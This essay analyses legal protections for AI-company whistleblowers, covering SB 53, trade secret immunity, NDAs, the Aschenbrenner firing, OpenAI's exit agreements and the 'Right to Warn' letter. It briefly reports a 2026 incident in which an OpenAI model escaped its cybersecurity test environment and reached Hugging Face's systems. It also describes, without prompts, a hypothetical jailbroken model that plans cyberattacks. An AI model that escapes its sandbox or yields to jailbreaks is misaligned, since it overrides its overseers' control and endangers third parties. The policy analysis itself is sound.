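# Should AI insiders take safety concerns to regulators or to the press? Secrecy, security and credibility

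## What an AI employee may disclose, and to whom

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who might act on it. At companies that build advanced AI models, insiders are often the only people who know how a model behaved in safety tests. US rules on disclosing that knowledge come from a mix of state employment statutes, federal trade secret law and private contracts, and most of them predate the technology. The issue became a public dispute in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

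Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give a hypothetical case, slightly adapted here, that shows the difficulties. A company trains a model that beats its competitors on most benchmarks. A routine internal test finds that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around the safeguards), the model will plan cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company is under pressure to match its rivals, so it releases the model with added safeguards that its own testers think anyone could circumvent. No law clearly forbids the release, but one of the testers thinks someone should be told about the danger.

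An AI employee can report a safety concern internally, to a manager, a company hotline or the board. She can also report it to government, usually in confidence, by going to a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislature. Or she can disclose it publicly by talking to a journalist or a campaign group. An internal report keeps the company's secrets inside the company, but the people who receive it may be the ones who approved the model's release. A journalist can bring outside pressure but will want proof, which consists largely of hazardous details, meaning information that would help someone misuse or copy the model. Whatever the employee adds to make her warning more credible tends to compromise either secrecy or security.

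Whether an AI employee goes to a regulator or to the press, she faces two legal questions: whether the company can sue her or a prosecutor can charge her for what she disclosed, and whether the company may fire or otherwise punish her for it. The questions are separate, so a worker who is immune from suit can still lawfully lose her job.

### Liability for the disclosure

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the clearest example at an AI company, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Unpublished training methods, or algorithmic secrets, can also qualify, and a company could argue that its test results do. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code, sets a maximum prison sentence of ten years for theft of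 a trade secret. The offender must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. An engineer who takes weights to a rival is much more likely to meet that test than a tester who discloses a safety concern. A civil suit requires no such motive, so the tester is more likely to be sued by the company than prosecuted.

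Congress made an exception for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It came from an amendment by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's report, which Whistleblowers Blog's *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2016) quotes, gave its purpose as protecting people who disclose secrets to law enforcement in confidence. The immunity extends to criminal and civil liability under both federal and state trade secret law, and contractors and consultants have it as well as employees. A disclosure outside court has to meet every one of these conditions:

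- The person makes it in confidence. A leak to a newspaper fails here.
- It goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. Any official will do, and the attorney option lets a worker take advice before deciding anything.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Suspicion is enough, and the worker need not turn out to be right, but there has to be some law that she suspects the company of breaking.

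A separate clause allows trade secrets in court filings if the person files them under seal.

The tester in the hypothetical fails the last condition on the list. She has found a danger and cannot name a law.

The immunity also applies only to liability under trade secret law. The U.S. Code provision does not mention breach of contract, and it expressly preserves liability for acts such as gaining unlawful access to the material, so how a worker gathers her evidence can matter as much as whom she gives it to. Troutman's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, a law firm's advice to companies, recommends examining how the whistleblower disclosed the secrets. It also cites a 2018 California case in which an employee took a laptop without authorisation and forwarded confidential information to her personal email address. The company's computer-fraud claim survived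 her motion to dismiss.

### Protection from retaliation

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters most. It bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not protect her if she reports a concern without suspecting a violation, even if she tells only her manager.

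Under subdivision (g), in the text on FindLaw, the section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". An employee could therefore meet every condition of the federal immunity, owe the company no damages for misappropriation, and still have to rebut the argument that state law allowed the company to fire her.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, goes further for a much smaller group. Its whistleblower provisions bind "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report violations of SB 53's own transparency rules. They may also report a "specific and substantial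 danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. A single incident, to which the model contributes materially, must threaten to kill or badly injure over 50 people or to cause property losses above $1 billion, and the risk of it must be both foreseeable and material. The incident must also take a listed form:

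- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, in which the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a threshold of 100 people and protection for contractors, which were in an earlier draft but are not in the enacted law.

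The hypothetical falls outside this definition because tens of millions of dollars is far short of a billion, and because the model plans its attacks at a human's request. LawAI's later analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that the law doesn't cover a cyberattack under human direction, however large it is.

SB 53 also limits the report's recipients to the state Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The list omits journalists and California's Office of Emergency Services, which takes incident reports from the companies.

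It is also unclear how many people have this protection. The term "covered employees" could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few staff assigned to catastrophic risk. In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The burden of proof favours employees who do qualify. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for such companies, so any real deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

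In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, find it unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body would have been protected. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, an omission that the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, regards as a mistake. Under the enacted text, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

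### Nondisclosure agreements

Contracts can silence people whom the statutes would protect. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, though they sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. An employee cannot know beforehand what a court would do, so she has to pay a lawyer to predict it. If the company sues, she also has to pay for her defense, possibly after losing her salary.

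The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, interviewed specialists at six organisations for its report *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Most of them said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs deter employees from reporting concerns, and some added that fear of an expensive legal fight does too. They said these NDAs deter employees even when a court would probably not enforce them, because employees may not understand that. GAO chose the organisations by judgment and did not try to count the reports that NDAs had stopped, so the interviews are good evidence that NDAs deter reports but do little to show how many.

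Lawmakers can declare such contracts unenforceable, or they can forbid companies to write them. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the first approach helps only people who have already spoken, and does little for a researcher still deciding whether to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, takes the second approach. Its Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions for such obstruction, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 takes a similar approach for the small group it covers, and a frontier developer may not even "enter into" a contract that blocks a protected report. Ben Gantt, writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, considers this one of the law's broader features, because a company cannot undo the protection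 with a sweeping NDA. However, the ban covers only protected reports, so it does not affect an NDA that stops an employee from talking to the press.

### Why not protect every disclosure?

If a statute protected anything an employee disclosed about a frontier model, to anyone, a rival could hire one engineer with access to the weights and receive them as a "disclosure", leaving the original developer with no remedy. LawAI argues that, in the longer term, a company has less reason to invest in research if its competitors will shortly have the results. Secrecy can also protect the public, because details of a dangerous capability can help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. In the hypothetical, the tester's best evidence would be the prompts that worked and the attack plans that the model wrote. A court could decide afterwards that she had acted in bad faith, or carelessly, but it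 could not make the material secret again. The California Legislature accepted a version of this argument when it exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law, saying that their release "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

Secrecy can also hide the danger itself. Katyal (2026) argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, that companies routinely use intellectual property claims to deflect scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, but disclosure may destroy the secret, so companies assert the claim and courts tend to defer. The article cites Diebold, a voting machine maker that pulled out of North Carolina rather than place its source code in escrow as state law required.

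Katyal writes about discrimination by algorithms, and not all of the argument applies to AI safety. Publishing working attack prompts might help attackers, a risk that publishing a biased scoring formula doesn't carry. But Katyal favours the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which allows only confidential disclosure, so the two sides hardly disagree about reports to officials. They disagree about what an employee should do when a confidential report would lead to no action. Katyal also recounts the case of Christopher Wylie, who told the press how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements by doing so, and federal inquiries followed.

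### The tester's position on each route

If she reports internally, the risk is retaliation. Trade secret law and her NDA should give her little trouble, because the information stays with people entitled to have it. On the facts given, she can't point to a violation or to a catastrophic risk as California defines it, so neither statute protects her. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to run an anonymous channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, and LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify who made a report. Otherwise she depends on company policy and on the judge-made rule against dismissals that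 violate public policy, and it is hard to predict how courts will apply that rule.

If she goes to a government official, the same gap means she can be fired, and sued as well if she reveals trade secrets. A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of serious danger made internally or to government. She is in a much better position if she can identify a suspected violation. The original hypothetical may supply one, because in it the company publicly misrepresents its test results. Bullock and Arnold wrote it before SB 53, which now prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee, covered or not, may report a breach of that rule to a government agency under section 1102.5, and the federal immunity applies if the report is confidential.

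However, a lie about attacks that a human directs may not count as a lie about "catastrophic risk". Her lawyer might do better to compare the release with the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. The Attorney General might still not act. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene where a company has broken no law. But the office is willing to go to court. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

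If she talks to a journalist, she has no immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and neither California statute protects her from dismissal, even if the company has plainly broken the law or the danger is imminent. She can lower the risk of a trade secret claim by giving her conclusion and withholding the prompts and test data, but readers would then have only her word against the company's. A broad NDA may make even the conclusion confidential. She would then have to hope that a court would refuse to enforce the contract on grounds of public policy, and she would find out only after the company had sued her.

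## Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he says part of the reason was that he had taken a security concern to its board. He had joined in 2023 as an early member of the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, and that it was not clear what either man had leaked. It also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to force out the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous autumn.

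Aschenbrenner's side of the story comes mostly from *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It involves two documents. In 2023 he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security, which he sent to colleagues, executives and board members. The same year he wrote a brainstorming document about safety, which he sent to three researchers outside the company. OpenAI called the brainstorming document the leak. Patel confused the two at one point in the interview, and Aschenbrenner corrected him.

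### The security memo

Aschenbrenner says he wrote in the memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company had what he calls a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

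Within days, he says, the leadership told him it was very unhappy. The directors had apparently "hassled leadership about security". Human resources (HR) then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He recalls an HR employee telling him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he probably wasn't very diplomatic.

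Patel suggested in the company's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command. But a board exists to supervise management, so a memo to directors is still an internal report. HR reprimanded him even though the memo, if his account is right, had led the directors to press the executives about security.

### The brainstorming document

The document OpenAI objected to contained ideas on the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Aschenbrenner says he spent a day on it and sent it to the three researchers for feedback, which he describes as "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document linked to internal slides, but he says the link did not work for outsiders.

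Aschenbrenner says that when he pressed the company to say what in the document was confidential, it pointed to a line that mentioned planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting preparedness timelines. He had not considered this sensitive, because OpenAI had published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the superalignment team, and Altman often said similar things in public. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024) also notes that OpenAI had publicly said it wanted to solve alignment in four years.

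That answer is good but incomplete, because a company might reasonably treat an internal plan that assumes AGI by a certain date as more sensitive than a public goal of solving a research problem in four years. Still, it is hard to see how the line could have helped a rival or a foreign government build anything.

The charge of leaking is awkward for Aschenbrenner because he had complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. But the memo was about weights and algorithmic secrets, and nothing in his description of the brainstorming document suggests that it contained either. The cluster reference is the one detail he thought sensitive enough to remove, so the strength of the charge depends largely on whether he missed anything else sensitive.

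### "A firing and not a warning"

The dismissal began with a chat with a lawyer that, Aschenbrenner says, "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved in it. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He told Patel that he thought the board should probably resign, but that the letter should have called for an independent board to replace it.

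OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues, went through his digital records and found that he had shared the brainstorming document, by then more than six months old. He says that, besides the leak, the company accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who received the document. He replies that he was not trying to hide anything, since he had shared it as a Google Doc from his work account. The company also disliked how he was "engaging on policy". He had told outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

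The most serious part of his account is his claim that OpenAI told him the earlier warning about the memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning". He told Patel that the alleged leak was the main charge, and that the HR warning raised the penalty from a second warning to dismissal. That is somewhat narrower than Transformer's headline, which has him fired for raising security concerns to the board.

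Even the narrower claim could matter in court, because under the burden of proof in California's SB 53, an employer that had made the statement Aschenbrenner describes would find it very hard to show that it would have fired him anyway. But SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and the state's general whistleblower statute requires a suspected violation of law. Aschenbrenner complained of weak security, and in the interview he named no law he thought OpenAI had broken.

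He was also just short of his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed its exit paperwork, which in other cases barred departing staff from criticising the company. He declined, which suggests that he cared about being free to speak, but it doesn't make his memory of events more reliable.

### OpenAI's reply and the 2023 breach

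OpenAI denies that the memo had anything to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal. After the interview, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reason he was dismissed, NDTV reported. The company repeated the denial in July 2024 to the New York Times, whose report also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said OpenAI appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security, particularly of one incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

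The incident in the Times report was a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its models. According to two anonymous sources, executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state.

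In Aschenbrenner's version, he was already working at OpenAI and had written the memo when the incident happened, but in the company's version the incident was over before he arrived. Either someone has the sequence wrong or there were two incidents. The Times assumed there was one, and reported that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast. But according to a footnote in Patel's transcript, at the words "a major security incident occurred", an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote doesn't identify the item or the incident he did mean.

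So Aschenbrenner may have meant a second incident that has never become public, in which case OpenAI's remark about the board is not a reply to his claim. If he did mean the early 2023 breach, his explanation of why he went to the board looks much weaker. Even then, directors who knew about the breach might not have known about the weaknesses he described in the memo.

OpenAI's denial could also be sincere even if a warning for the way Aschenbrenner raised his concerns counted against him, because the company could see that as separate from the concerns themselves. In the statement that the Times printed, Bourgeois neither confirmed nor denied that HR had given him such a warning.

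### Checking the two accounts

In *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) sided with Aschenbrenner but stressed that this was only one side of the story. He argued that if this document was the worst OpenAI could find in all of Aschenbrenner's records, Aschenbrenner had been far more careful than the typical AI lab employee. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that Aschenbrenner fully reported what the search found, which only OpenAI could confirm. Mowshowitz also noted that he had seen no denials from the company, but Bourgeois's statement to the Times has since weakened that point.

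Later reporting has added personal details but little evidence. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, spoke to more than a dozen people, including friends and former colleagues, and repeated both accounts of the firing. Some colleagues remembered Aschenbrenner as abrasive. Two people told Goldman they had overheard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) OpenAI had. Both men deny this through spokespeople, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark played no part in the dismissal. If the story is true, Aschenbrenner was less careful with secrets than he suggests, but that would not make the brainstorming document a leak.

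The paperwork would be far more useful than recollections. The HR warning would show whether the company objected to what he wrote or to his sending it to directors. The copy that the three researchers received would show what he had taken out. Neither would show how OpenAI treated other employees who sent drafts to outsiders, and his suggestion that the leak was a pretext depends heavily on that comparison. He says he has since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues and that they all thought the firing was insane, but they may have been judging mainly by what he told them.

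Another reason some people discount Aschenbrenner is what he did next. On the day the interview came out, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake if the United States fell behind, and he was launching a hedge fund on the same theme. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* (2026) reports that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion, and NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* (2026) reports that they fell to $10 billion in a technology selloff that July. In November 2026 he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

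A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about existential risk think Aschenbrenner "sold out". Others dislike that he raised money on excitement about AGI while encouraging a race with China, and some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing for this before he left OpenAI. An investor who gains when markets take AGI seriously has a motive to exaggerate, so it is fair to be careful with his forecasts, but that motive is not evidence about whether HR warned him in 2023. His financial interest did affect how his public disclosure came across, because he gave his first full account of the firing in the same four-hour interview as his investment thesis.

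### Later dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* (2026) that the company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As in Aschenbrenner's case, OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she raised, and outsiders cannot check this, although in her case nobody alleges a leak.

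The closest parallel came around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research firm that OpenAI had asked to independently audit the Hugging Face hack. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's claim that the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email, and that the company had given her that access for recruiting. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the firings to METR.

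Korbak, like Aschenbrenner, says that he followed normal practice when he dealt with outside researchers. The 2026 firings could be a sign that OpenAI enforces its information rules consistently, which would help its case against Aschenbrenner, or that it has again used vague rules against safety staff. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the three shared.

The law gives such employees little help in either case. Commenting on the 2026 firings, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote the hypothetical about the tester, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to external AI safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). On that view, Aschenbrenner would have had no protection for sharing his brainstorming document either, however harmless it was. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot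 make AI safe on its own* (2026), the three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, made a more modest request to OpenAI's safety committees for clear procedures for working with outside groups. They wrote that if last month's normal conduct was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is".

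## The OpenAI exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The exit paperwork that Aschenbrenner turned down became public about a month after OpenAI fired him. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

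Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, was one of those who refused. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kokotajlo said the paperwork and OpenAI's messages made it clear that he would lose his equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more to them than the equity.

In June, lawyers for one or more current or former employees complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. Journalists and the regulator received much the same complaint within a few weeks of each other.

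### What each route achieved

After the first Vox story, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. The following Wednesday, according to Gizmodo, Vox obtained leaked documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. He may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature made his explanation harder to accept.

The next day, 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from the ban on criticism and removing it from future exit paperwork. The ban stayed in force where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI took these steps within six days of the first story, before anyone had complained to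 the SEC.

Some former employees were unsure whether the release was binding or what it covered. OpenAI's email to William Saunders said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, whose agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, did not know whether an informal email had any legal force. Jeremy Schlatter was free to criticise OpenAI but thought he still could not reveal that he had ever been forbidden to, so he asked HR for permission to disclose it. Piper, who had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, was nonetheless confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. According to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024), the company later told senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former staff and had sent a second notice in July.

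The SEC complaint concerned the contracts' effect on reports to government, which the May changes had not clearly dealt with. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
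- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

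In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Kohn (2024), says he followed the complaint with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, asking for an immediate investigation. He told The Washington Post (2024) that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC representative would not confirm that the complaint existed, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) was still asking Altman how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since the start of 2023.

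A fine might not have troubled OpenAI much. In 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 under the same SEC rule, a penalty that Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes as a significant drop from many earlier ones. But Kohn also wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA and to make the company tell all past and current employees that they could report violations, neither of which journalists can order.

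So going to the press produced a publicly visible result faster. This is good evidence that coverage can get an AI company to act, at least on a matter like this one, but not that the press is generally the better route. The SEC works in confidence, so it may have done more than outsiders know. The two routes also became hard to separate in July, when Grassley's office gave the letter to the Post and several senators wrote to Altman. OpenAI's second notice may have been a response to the senators, the newspaper, the SEC or its own unhappy staff.

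The exit agreements were also unusually easy for a journalist to cover. Vox could examine the contracts without learning anything that would help someone misuse a model, and readers needed no technical knowledge to understand them. OpenAI could fix most of the problem with an email. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has evidence that is harder to publish, and asks the company to give up much more.

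The May changes also left most restrictions on speech in place. Barnes pointed out that a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, because the confidentiality agreements already cover anything an employee saw inside the company.

### The four principles

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Saunders, a signatory, told Business Insider that Aschenbrenner's firing and OpenAI's NDAs had led to the letter's demands.

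The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal conduct, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
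3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The letter qualifies its fourth principle by saying that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

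Under the letter's definition, an adequate process must reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024, but an internal hotline would not have met that standard, so under the fourth principle its employees could have gone public immediately. That principle also lacks the third's proviso about trade secrets. It doesn't specify who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed, or how long an employee must wait for an answer.

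### Achiam's objection and the replies

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form but called the letter's version "obviously crazy". In posts on X quoted by Mowshowitz, Achiam argued that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information can be dangerous even when the motive is good, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He would have accepted a narrower request for the freedom to discuss risk without using confidential material.

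Achiam also thought the letter endangered an informal bargain, under which lab employees had always been free to voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept the company's secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to reveal those secrets, he expected product teams to stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Safety work would then suffer, because researchers left out of those meetings couldn't object to a launch.

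Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this didn't have to happen. Colleagues had asked for her view on the ethics of launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they didn't want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections. It is weaker evidence about Achiam's main worry, because she did not describe telling her colleagues that she might publish what she heard. Neither offered evidence about what happens in a company where staff have that right.

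Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, argued that employees needed more than a right to discuss public information, because AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments and outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. He thought the document was good, but that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time to do it properly. An employee who discovered this could complain only to the company, and going public might mean dismissal and a lawsuit for damages.

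This is a serious problem for Achiam's narrower version. The fact that a team had three days for a test that needs three weeks is confidential, but it is also what the public would need to know. Under Achiam's rule, the employee could say that AI is risky in general but not that her employer had skipped a test.

Achiam overstated his case, because under the letter's text employees would have to try an adequate process first and avoid unnecessary disclosures. But he was right that the principle is vague. The employee herself would decide whether the process had failed, and the company would have promised in advance not to punish her if she judged badly.

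Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, although he doubted that companies would manage the third. He rejected the fourth as written, because he didn't think any promise not to retaliate would be credible and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He argued that in an extreme case, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball someone for raising the alarm.

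That rule discourages frivolous leaks, but it also discourages people who can't afford to lose their salary or equity, regardless of what they know. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, defended the fourth principle as a way to get companies to build a proper reporting process, since employees could go to the public until their company created one. Mowshowitz accepted that companies, or at least OpenAI, probably would not build one unless failing to do so had consequences.

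### Which disclosures are dangerous?

Achiam did not specify what confidential information he had in mind, and the danger varies a great deal:

- Model weights are the most dangerous thing to leak, since whoever gets them can try to strip out the model's safeguards. It is hard to think of a safety warning that needs them.
- Unpublished training methods would help rivals and foreign governments to catch up. They could matter to a warning about a risky method, but an employee can usually describe the risk without giving the recipe.
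- Working ways past a model's safeguards are useful to attackers at once, and stay useful until the company fixes the flaw. The same goes for specific holes in a company's security, such as those that Aschenbrenner's memo might have described.
- Results of tests for dangerous abilities are harder to classify. A bare statement that a model can plan a serious cyberattack gives no instructions, but it tells criminals that the model is worth trying and rivals that the ability is within reach. Prompts and transcripts would give away far more.
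- Broken promises, skipped tests and contract terms give an attacker little or nothing. At most, news that a company had skipped its cybersecurity tests might suggest where to look for weaknesses.

LawAI is among those who worry that public disclosures could make dangerous capabilities easier to replicate. That is a good reason not to protect the publication of attack prompts, but it doesn't justify silence about a missed safety test, and even less about an exit agreement. An NDA that covers everything an employee learns at work restricts all three disclosures equally.

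A better reply for Achiam is that employees will sometimes misjudge what is harmless. A tester may leave a detail in a document because she doesn't see how someone could combine it with other information. This is a reason to have someone else, such as a trusted reporting office, check the material before publication.

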